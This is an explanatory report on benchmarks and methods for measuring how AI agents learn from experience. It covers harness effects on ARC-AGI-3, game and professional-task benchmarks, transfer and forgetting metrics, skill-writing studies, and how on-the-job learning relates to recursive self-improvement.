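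To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the baseline is 40 actions and an agent needs 80, the agent has used twice as much experience. The score reflects this efficiency as well as completion, so trying every possible move is a poor strategy.

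The standard is higher than an average player's performance, because the baseline leaves out people who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

When experience is measured by counting actions, an agent can do any amount of thinking before each move without adding to the count. ARC Prize therefore reports the cost of each run next to the score.

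### One model, two harnesses

Early scores were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8 per cent. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was still so low, because the same model had finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI found that the harness was much of the reason. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced one-sixth as many output tokens.

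OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found the same kind of effect in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model on unpublished games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the hidden reasoning and compact long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
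|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The weights are the same in both harnesses. Astra scored almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort when its earlier reasoning was available. Without that reasoning, its score depended strongly on effort, perhaps because it had to rebuild its understanding of the game at each step. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

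A figure for how fast Astra learns is therefore meaningful only if the harness is reported with it. The 62.7 per cent figure measures how well the model learns when it has to decide for itself what to write down. The model and OpenAI's software together achieve 99.9 per cent, and that combination is closer to what a customer would use. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

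Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW, which had made the same comparison, notes that these scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement between two models released within months of each other.

The Standard harness treats every provider alike, but it discards a model's earlier reasoning, which hurts models that have learned to rely on that reasoning more than models that have learned to write everything down. ARC Prize now reports both results. Harness developers also publish their own figures. One of them, Strands Agents, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent. The company was testing its own product, so its figure needs outside confirmation.

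Even a perfect score would show only a narrow kind of learning. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they are not as open-ended as the real world. The score also measures learning only within each game, so it does not show whether the agent would start the next game with an advantage.

### Games with rules that nobody would guess

For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text-based games, which don't require a model to interpret pictures. The games have hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, a player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. A model cannot know such a rule from training, so it has to discover it by playing.

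An agent plays each game for several episodes, each a complete play-through with a final score. Fifteen games have five episodes each. The other five, which are the hardest, have ten each and count three times as much in the averages. Ten of the twenty games are identical in every episode, while the rest change their characters, menus or layouts between episodes but keep the same underlying rules. Each agent plays the full set of episodes for every game three times, with no memory of the earlier runs.

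Li and colleagues scale scores so that 100 is the best known or estimated result, then report four measures. The peak is the highest score in each trial, averaged over the three trials. The mean is the average score over all episodes. Learning gain is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few, with two episodes at each end in short games and three in long ones. This differs from gain in the previous section, which compares runs with and without experience. The learning slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores.

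Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 55 and 60 in five successive episodes. Its peak is 60 and its mean is 43. Its learning gain, the mean of the last two scores minus the mean of the first two, is 57.5 − 25, or 32.5. Its slope is 10.5 points per episode. An agent that scored 60 in every episode would have the same peak and a higher mean, but no learning gain.

The team ran 11 models in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, and also ran two of them in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows some of the results.

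| Player | Harness | Mean | Peak | Slope | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 61.0 | 80.1 | 5.2 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 56.1 | 76.2 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 51.1 | 72.5 | 6.3 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 41.1 | 57.0 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
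| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 54.8 | 74.3 | 5.7 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 22.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Best person in each game | none | 53.5 | 84.3 | 7.3 | 21.6 |
| Average person | none | 31.2 | 43.6 | 2.7 | 10.4 |

In OpenCode, Opus 5.5 scored highest but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, though its lead in learning gain was only about 2 points. The harness mattered more than many differences between models. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex raised its peak score by 17 points, from well below that of Opus 5 in OpenCode to the same level. This agrees with the Astra result, which came from a different research group and used different games.

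### Keeping records or writing lessons

Li and colleagues also compared methods for carrying experience between episodes. One places the full record of earlier episodes in the context. Reflexion writes lessons after each episode, and ReasoningBank turns each episode into a few reusable lessons. Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows from successful episodes only. EvoTest rewrites a guiding prompt and a program that tracks the state of the game. In the control condition, the agent kept nothing. The table gives the mean score, with the learning gain in brackets.

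| What the agent kept | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 48.0 (+16.9) | 48.2 (+11.4) | 37.3 (+5.9) |
| Reflexion | 40.4 (+14.8) | 48.8 (+11.6) | 34.4 (+3.6) |
| EvoTest | 48.0 (+1.8) | 51.3 (+9.4) | 31.8 (+7.4) |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 (+8.3) | 45.3 (+12.3) | 32.5 (−0.4) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 (+4.8) | 37.8 (+0.7) | 28.9 (−2.9) |
| Nothing | 31.9 (+0.3) | 36.6 (−5.1) | 30.5 (−0.1) |

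Agents with no memory did not improve, so the later episodes were not simply easier. Keeping full records raised Kimi K3's mean by 16 points, Opus 5's by 12 and GPT-5 Mini's by 7. Opus 5's learning gain without memory should have been near zero but was −5.1, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little.

The paper stresses that full records can beat written lessons. This is clearest for Kimi K3, but Opus 5 had a higher mean with EvoTest and Reflexion than with full records. Averaged over the three models, full records had the highest mean, learning gain and slope, while Reflexion had the highest peak. The finding fits earlier experiments in which repeated rewriting damaged good lessons, but it does not show that written lessons are useless.

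With EvoTest, Kimi K3 had the same mean score as with full records, but almost no learning gain. EvoTest's prompt may have helped the model play better from the start, or the model may have learned nearly everything after the first episode. Agent Workflow Memory did worst of the five methods. It ignores failed episodes, so it has little to learn from in an unfamiliar game, where most early attempts fail.

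The lessons an agent writes for itself can be too broad. In a game about combining gems, an agent using EvoTest tried one combination, which failed. Its rewritten prompt then ruled out a whole class of combinations, including some that would have worked, and the agent never scored above 83 out of a possible 791. An Opus 5 agent in OpenCode made a similar mistake in the same game. After a failure, it decided never to combine third-tier gems and kept repeating a plan worth 426. Models therefore risk drawing too broad a conclusion with or without a special memory method.

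The paper also says that OpenCode beats the memory methods with the same model. That holds for Kimi K3 and Opus 5 but not for GPT-5 Mini, whose peak was 34.0 in OpenCode and 48.7 in the simpler setup with no memory. In OpenCode, the model chooses when to review its notes or run a calculation, and a weak model may choose badly.

For the games that change between episodes, Li and colleagues compared each model's slope with its slope in a version that stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points per episode when the details changed, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In one game, Opus 5 applied a rule about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss again. GPT-5 Mini made a cruder error in a game about choosing dishes for a king. In three of the five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, even though the king had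 rejected dishes in that position.

All these results come from the team that designed the games. Li and a co-author also helped to develop EvoTest, but the comparison does not clearly favour it, so bias towards their own method is less of a worry. Independent runs with more trials would show whether the smaller differences hold.

### What the comparison with people leaves open

Li and colleagues report that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. The best players' peak score was 84.3, and Opus 5 in Claude Code came within 2.5 points of it. The human score uses only the best player in each game, so it may combine results from as many as 20 people, whereas an agent's score averages three trials. The average student had a peak of 43.6, below every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini. The team ran Opus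 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra only in OpenCode, so a better harness might have closed the remaining gap with the best players.

The researchers compared how the top three players in each repeating game and Opus 5 agents played. People changed their sequence of actions more from one episode to the next, with an average similarity of 0.54, against 0.66 for the agents. After a worse episode, people set a new personal best in the next one in 13 of 39 cases (33 per cent), compared with 22 per cent for agents. These results fit the idea that people explore more and agents settle too early on a plan that only partly works. But the sample is small, and choosing players for their high peak scores favours those who found something new late in the game.

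Agents persisted longer than students when the work was tedious. In a game where the player tests a hidden machine and predicts its output, one of the two best students ran 40 tests in the first episode, then 17, 17, 1 and 0 in the next four. In one trial, an Opus 5 agent wrote a program to search for the machine's rules, then checked whether any other set of rules would fit. It scored 100 in its last two episodes.

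## Measuring transfer and forgetting across different tasks

An agent that has mastered one unfamiliar game may or may not have an advantage when it starts the next, and learning the second game may make it worse at the first. Researchers can't detect either effect by tracking progress on a single task, so they test the agent repeatedly on several tasks as it learns them.

### The table of scores

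Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the classic method for neural networks. A model learns a series of tasks one after another. After each task, the tester measures its accuracy on every task in the series, including those it finished long ago and those still to come. With three tasks, the results might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
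|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After task 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the model has learned task i, and T is the number of tasks, then

backward transfer = Σᵢ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] / (T − 1), for i from 1 to T − 1.

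In the example, accuracy on task 1 fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and accuracy on task 2 from 0.80 to 0.75. Backward transfer is therefore (−0.20 − 0.05) / 2, or −0.125. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting, and a positive value means that learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the model has not yet trained on. With b(i) as the accuracy of the untrained model on task i,

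forward transfer = Σᵢ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] / (T − 1), for i from 2 to T.

Here it is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.15.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also report the average accuracy at the end of training, and in their results the system with the best backward transfer was not the most accurate. They used 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes through each task's data, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 0.43 and backward transfer of −0.40. Their own method, which stores some examples from each task and adjusts any update that would increase the error on them, had an average accuracy of 0.89 and backward transfer of −0.02. A separate small network for each task forgot nothing, but its average accuracy was only 0.67.

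Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers use the same names for different formulas. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines backward transfer as the average of the scores on earlier tasks, without subtracting anything. By that definition, the model in the example has backward transfer of 0.68. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) measures forward transfer after the model has trained on the new task, by comparing its score with that of a separate model trained on that task alone.

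### When the learner is an agent with a memory

For agents, a stateless run is a better baseline than the untrained network used in the 2017 formula, because a language model can already do part of most office tasks.

Testing an agent can also change it, because the agent may save notes while it repeats an old task. A network doesn't learn from a test unless someone trains it on the results. The tester of an agent therefore has to copy its weights and memory store, run the test on the copy and then discard the copy.

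The repeated test also needs new examples. If the invoice assistant kept a copy of Monday's finished invoice, it could resubmit that file without having learned the layout. A new order from the same customer would show whether it still knows the layout.

An agent may score low on an old task because it deleted the relevant note or because the harness retrieved a different one, as happened with the similar household chores in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The tester can tell these causes apart by recording which notes reached the context. No such record exists when the lessons are in the weights. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), three training methods taught a model to write workflows for using software tools, and it got between 77 and 84 per cent of them exactly right. Training on other tasks then quickly destroyed this ability. A benchmark that tested each task only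 once, soon after training on it, would have counted all three methods as successful.

### Tasks that have something in common

A test can also fail to detect transfer because nothing learned in one of its tasks would help with another. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) compared two kinds of task stream. In a compositional stream, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. For example, an office task stream might start with writing a currency converter and later include writing an invoice script that needs one. A naive stream doesn't guarantee that later tasks can reuse earlier work.

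The benefit of memory may be undetectable on a random stream of tasks if few of them are related to earlier ones. Suppose an agent without memory solves half of 100 tasks, and a relevant earlier lesson raises its chance of solving a task by 20 percentage points. If only 5 tasks have a relevant predecessor, memory raises the average score by one point. That gain would go unnoticed, because the difference between two runs of 100 tasks typically varies by about 7 points through luck. If 80 tasks have a relevant predecessor, memory raises the average score by 16 points.

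Shu and colleagues tested several memory designs on coding, research and language reasoning. The designs differed little on naive streams but showed clearer differences in plasticity on compositional streams. On naive streams and separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse. Naive streams are still worth running because real work also includes many unrelated jobs. A good result on a compositional stream shows that an agent can reuse a lesson, but not how often it will be able to do so in real work.

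Benchmarks that control the relations between tasks may not test whether agents can discover patterns. LifelongAgentBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses interdependent tasks with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Asawa and colleagues object that it builds these tasks around skills named in advance, such as particular database operations, so agents never have to discover a hidden pattern. EmbodiedCLBench (2026), a test for agents that perform physical tasks, also fixes the relation beforehand by having an agent complete two basic tasks and then attempt a harder one that combines them.

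### Five levels of professional work

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses related tasks from 89 professional roles. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 ladders, each with five assignments in the same job. An agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failed.

In one ladder, a team has built a chip around an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, checks the chip's security and finally writes a notice for customers about known faults. The agent needs the list of fixes from the first level again in later levels.

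The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Each worked through all the ladders in the same order. The models' weights were frozen, but agents could keep notes and skills throughout. In the first run, agents had one submission per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. The table shows some of the results.

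| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with retry | Full ladders, with retry | Cost, one submission | Cost, with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 | $411 | $721 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 | $221 | $506 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 | $168 | $211 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 16 | $45 | $97 |
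| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4 | $32 | $48 |

Sixteen of the 17 combinations did better with feedback and a retry, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points.

### Does the exam show learning across levels?

A retry can produce that gain even if the agent carries no lesson from one level to the next. Suppose an agent starts every level afresh and passes each level it reaches with a probability of 60 per cent. On average it will pass 27.7 per cent of all levels, because every failure ends a ladder. If a retry turns one failure in eight into a pass, the probability rises to 65 per cent and the average to 32.8 per cent. That gain of 5.2 points is almost exactly the median.

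Agents were also more likely to pass the levels they reached later in a ladder. With one submission, the median pass rate was 50 per cent for the second level among agents that had passed the first, and 75 per cent for the fifth among those that had passed the fourth. The rate would rise even without learning, because agents drop out of the ladders they find hard. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of passing each level in half the ladders and a 30 per cent chance in the rest, it would pass 60 per cent of first levels, 75 per cent of the second levels it reached and 84 per cent of the third. The paper notes this problem and doesn't claim that the rising rates prove learning.

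The CLE Team writes that resetting the harness before each ladder, with everything else unchanged, would measure the contribution of retained knowledge, but it reports no such run. Even that comparison wouldn't show what agents learn within a ladder. The exam could be used to test this, because an agent can start at any level with prepared versions of the earlier files. A tester could give those files to a fresh agent and to one that had worked through the earlier levels, then compare their scores on level 4. Both agents need the same files because 88 of the 120 ladders refer back to files from earlier levels.

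The low scores are equally hard to interpret. The paper presents them as evidence that agents struggle to learn from experience, but the grading is also very strict. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of meeting each item independently would pass 68 per cent of first levels and 47 per cent of fifth levels. The AI evaluator also adds some noise. It agreed with human graders on 96.9 per cent of individual items. If its errors were independent, it would match them on every item of an average checklist only about 42 per cent of the time. Agreement on whole levels could be much higher, because the errors probably cluster and many would not change whether a level passes, but the paper reports agreement only for individual items.

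The exam gives better evidence about harnesses. Hermes-Agent beat OpenClaw on all six models that both harnesses ran, averaging 28.2 per cent of levels against 16.8 per cent when retries were allowed. It also used nearly twice as many tokens, and better memory is only one possible reason for its lead.

### Do agents turn experience into reusable skills?

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, ran the control that the exam lacks. They gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work). The tasks ran from easy to hard. After each one, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills. As a control, it attempted every task in a separate run with no history and no skills. Experience raised the score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison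 counts only tasks where both runs produced a valid answer.

To measure how much the skills contributed, the team added a condition in which agents kept their history and feedback but could not write skills. Two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted three of the fields this way. They averaged 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. The skills therefore added nothing on average, but they helped with short answers that had to be exactly right. On those, agents with skills scored higher in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended answers, history alone did better in five of six.

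Part of the benefit may come from learning the answer format required for grading. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex gave the exact answer in 32 per cent of short-answer tasks without experience and in 86 per cent with it, whether or not it could write skills. If much of that gain comes from learning the format, it would be less useful outside the benchmark.

GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. The team adds on the *ContinualSkillBench* discussion page that, in early tests, retrieving records of similar past tasks did worse than keeping the whole history in context.

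Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, reach a more favourable view of skills. They chose 20 tasks that an agent usually fails without instructions but can solve with a skill written by a person. A model saw one example of each task and wrote a skill for it, and a fixed agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used these skills on all 100 variants of the tasks. The agent solved 10.2 per cent without skills and 74.5 per cent with the human-written ones. Every method of generating skills improved on the score without skills, and the best reached about 39 per cent, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap to the human-written skills.

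Outside feedback improved the skills that models wrote. For one of the six models, the score was 30.3 per cent after a single attempt, 26.5 per cent when the model tested and revised its skill alone, and 34.0 per cent when it could question a teacher with access to the human-written skill. With more rounds of self-revision, the skills drifted away from what the task needed. Whether the agent used a skill also did not indicate how good the skill was. With the same model, the agent used 83 per cent of the skills from a structured skill-writing procedure, far more than from the other methods, but solved only 16.7 per cent of the tasks.

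*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether a lesson carries over to a different problem. In one part, an agent reads the start of a strange story and asks up to 20 questions, answered with yes, no or a few words, to work out what happened. It plays six stories with shrinking hints and reads the solution to each, then plays a seventh without hints. The first six solutions are useless for the seventh story, so only a better way of asking questions can help. In the control, the agent plays the seventh story without playing the other six first. Scores are out of 100.

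| Model | No experience | After six stories | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 | −2.6 to +9.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 | +7.4 to +20.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 | −0.8 to +9.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 | −22.5 to +4.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 | −1.3 to +14.3 |

Only Qwen's gain is clearly above zero. While hints were available, its scores averaged 50 points higher than without experience or hints, so a tester who saw only the first six stories would have badly overestimated what it learned. The intervals are wide because the test uses only seven stories, translated into four languages and repeated three times.

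In another part, the agent learns a calculation from one example and applies it to new numbers. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of 50 problems when the example included the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6 per cent when it included just the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell from 78 to 34 per cent. Running supplied code on new numbers is useful, but much easier than working out the method. In a third part, agents run a vending business for a simulated year. Their results aren't compared with those of agents without experience, so this part measures how steadily they work rather than how much they learn.

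These studies disagree about whether written skills are worth having, largely because they use different baselines. Zhong and colleagues compare an agent that has a skill with one that has nothing. Guan and colleagues use a harder test, in which the other agent has the same experience in its context, and find that the skill's advantage disappears. A skill could still be the better choice when the history is too long to load or when many agents need the same procedure.

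The studies also differ on how reliably experience helps. It helped in 14 of 15 cases for Guan and colleagues, but clearly helped only one of five models for Cheng and colleagues. Guan and colleagues' tasks share formats, procedures and feedback from the same grader, while Cheng and colleagues' stories share only a general strategy. Guan and colleagues also counted every positive difference as an improvement. By that standard, four of the five models improved on the stories. All three studies found that the stronger model is not reliably the better learner. None of them includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better.

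### What a sound test would include

A sound test could use three kinds of office work, such as invoices, price quotes and expense claims. Each would have 20 tasks and some house rules that the agent can learn only from corrections. The tester would run the same model in three ways: with a reset before every task, with its full history in context, and with the memory system under test. All three would need the same files, feedback, number of attempts and number of repetitions. Comparing the first two would show what experience adds, and comparing the last two would show what the memory system adds beyond keeping the full history in context.

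The test should present the three kinds of work in all six possible orders. With a single order, a high score at the end might only mean that the last tasks were easy. Tasks within a run share one memory, so the tester should calculate the margin of error from whole runs rather than treat the 60 tasks as independent.

After each block of 20 tasks, the tester would copy the agent and test the copy on new examples of all three kinds of task to fill in the table of scores. Such checks may also help developers improve agents. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a technical report from the company RELAI, Wang (2026) found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the improvement process guarded against losing earlier abilities.

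The test should also include drift. Partway through, the firm could move tax into a column on invoices but leave it on its own line in quotes. The tester should score the changed rule and the unchanged rules separately, because an agent can fail by still using the old rule or by applying the new one everywhere. The tester also has to update the expected answers for the invoices. Otherwise, a correct change would show up as forgetting in the backward transfer score.

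Cost figures should include maintaining the memory as well as doing the tasks. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, the run with retries cost $310 more for Opus 5 and passed 33 more levels, about $9 per additional level. For Sonnet 5, it cost $285 more and passed 79 more levels, less than $4 per additional level. A buyer might prefer Sonnet 5's result even though Opus 5 has the higher score.

Finally, people who know the trade but are new to the firm, as the agent is, should do the same tasks with the same corrections. Nobody can reset a person's memory, so a second group should do only the last block as a control. If the first group beats the second on that block, but the agent does no better with memory than without it, the tasks contain something to learn and the agent didn't learn it. If the first group does no better than the second, the test may be flawed.

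## From learning on the job to recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement consists of retained changes that make a system better at generating, evaluating or implementing further improvements. A system can gather task knowledge indefinitely during use without ever making such a change, because its learning procedure can stay fixed. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, from January 2026, treats learning during use and recursive self-improvement as the same thing, but the *Continual Learning Exam* separates them. In the notation of the first section, gaining task knowledge changes θ or s, while recursive self-improvement also changes the effective update procedure U.

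### Two notes in the same file

Suppose the invoice assistant saves the notes "Tax goes on its own line" and "Before saving a correction, ask which documents it covers". The first improves invoices, while the second could improve how the assistant learns every later rule.

Whether the note counts depends on whether it improves later learning. Suppose the employee used to repeat each new rule three times because the assistant kept applying it to the wrong documents. If the employee now has to state each rule only once, the assistant has become better at improving. If the employee has to repeat rules as often as before, the note hasn't improved the assistant's learning, even though it is about learning. Even a successful note may help only once. For the process to continue, better learning would have to help the assistant find a still better way to learn.

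Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in several ways. According to a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some people apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help produce better models, while others require growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says that no such system exists yet. People who agree on all the evidence can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

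Learning during use could contribute to recursive self-improvement in three ways. Many copies of a model could pool what they learn, research agents could carry lessons from one experiment to the next, or a system could rewrite its own learning procedure or harness.

### Pooling what many copies learn

Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if AI never automates AI research. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, learn on the job as people do, and combine what they learned. The model could then acquire the experience of every job its copies do, which no person can do. Patel thinks such a model might soon become, in effect, a superintelligence without further advances in algorithms.

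If 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, about one working year, they accumulate 20 million hours of experience. Much of that will be repetition. If 90 per cent of the hours teach nothing that another copy has not already learned, and merging loses half of what remains, the model still gains the equivalent of 1 million hours, or 500 working years for one person.

Each additional copy of a model adds less learning. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand to learn less. Suppose a problem arises on average once every 1,000 working years. A thousand copies have a 63 per cent chance of encountering it within a year, and 10,000 copies are almost certain to. Increasing the number to a million would only add experience with much rarer problems.

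Merging the experience of many agents may be harder than collecting it. According to Patel, the researcher Beren Millidge has suggested that specialised agents could send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. That training would risk catastrophic forgetting, and it would have to avoid teaching the model to apply one firm's invoice layout to another firm's invoices.

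No one has demonstrated this on anything like the scale Patel imagines. Cursor already pools its users' reactions every few hours, but its staff direct the retraining and the reported gains are small. Anthropic has shown pooling within a single research project, in which agents shared their findings as they investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Comparing agents with people also does not measure how much the sharing contributed.

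Pooling what a model's copies learn does not by itself produce recursive self-improvement. A model with a million hours of bookkeeping experience is a better bookkeeper, but it speeds up AI development only if some copies work on AI or if the copies' earnings and data go into the next model. Patel does not expect the first company that achieves continual learning to pull far ahead of its competitors, because its first version will be limited and they will soon copy it.

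### Research agents that remember earlier projects

In an autoresearch loop, an agent edits the code that trains a machine-learning model, runs it, and keeps the change if the result improves. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether agents do this better when they remember earlier projects. They gave five agents nine sequences of related tasks, 41 tasks in all:

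| Type of task | Sequences | Tasks | What could carry over | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying artificial data | 3 | 15 | ways to find useful signals among 150 columns | the rule that determines the answer |
| Finding an equation | 1 | 5 | ways to simplify by changing variables | the equation and its variables |
| Forecasting energy use and traffic | 3 | 13 | methods for daily and weekly cycles | the place, the network or the time between readings |
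| Predicting from real tables | 2 | 8 | ways to prepare data and choose models | the whole dataset |

The team designed the tasks to catch agents that copied old solutions. In the fourth equation task, for example, a symmetry that had been useful earlier no longer held. The team also gave the datasets neutral names so that agents could not recognise a famous one and recall its solution.

Each agent had frozen weights and 30 minutes per task. It did each sequence of tasks in a persistent run, which kept its conversation, code and results from one task to the next, and in a reset run, which did not. An agent could submit many solutions but had to choose a final one, and scores were based on hidden data.

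Qin and colleagues compared the first valid solution, the final solution and the efficiency of the search. Efficiency is the average of the best score so far over the full 30 minutes, counting zero until the agent has a valid solution. An agent that scores 80 points with its first valid solution and never improves has an efficiency of 64 if it finds that solution after 6 minutes, and 40 if it takes 15 minutes.

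The table shows the persistent run's advantage in points, averaged over the nine sequences. It leaves out the first task of each sequence, when there was nothing to remember.

| Agent | First solution | Efficiency | Final solution | Minutes to first solution, persistent / reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 9.5 / 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 |
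| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 7.7 / 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | 6.1 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 / 9.2 |

Experience made all five agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 had a clearly better final result. On average, the persistent runs led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the allotted time, 15.7 points at halfway and 1.2 points at the deadline.

Even the speed is less certain than the table suggests, because most comparisons use one pair of runs. When the team repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points. That variation is larger than the gain for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4 and nearly as large as the gain for Opus 5. The results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are much stronger.

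### Faster starts without better research

Most of the advantage came from reaching a valid solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues counted time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear lead, of 6.6 points. When they also subtracted that first solution's score, no agent kept a lead. Experience had taught the agents how to begin, which saves research time, but had not made them better at improving a solution they already had.

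Sonnet's better final scores came almost entirely from two sequences. It gained 41.2 points on the equations and 18.5 on one set of energy forecasts, but an average of 1.2 on the other seven sequences.

Another experiment tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Agents started each energy forecast in a fresh session, with summary cards from earlier tasks in the same sequence, cards from unrelated tasks, or no cards. Sonnet's final score was 14.7 points higher with relevant cards than with none, and 14.9 points higher with unrelated cards. For GPT-5.4, the differences were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Knowledge of energy forecasting therefore cannot explain these gains. The cards may have encouraged better working habits in general, or the runs without cards may have been unlucky.

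A longer history did not reliably help either. On the artificial data, the persistent advantage was larger in later tasks for four of the five agents. But GPT-5.4 searched much less efficiently on a weather forecasting task after six earlier tasks than after two or four, in a test with one run per history length.

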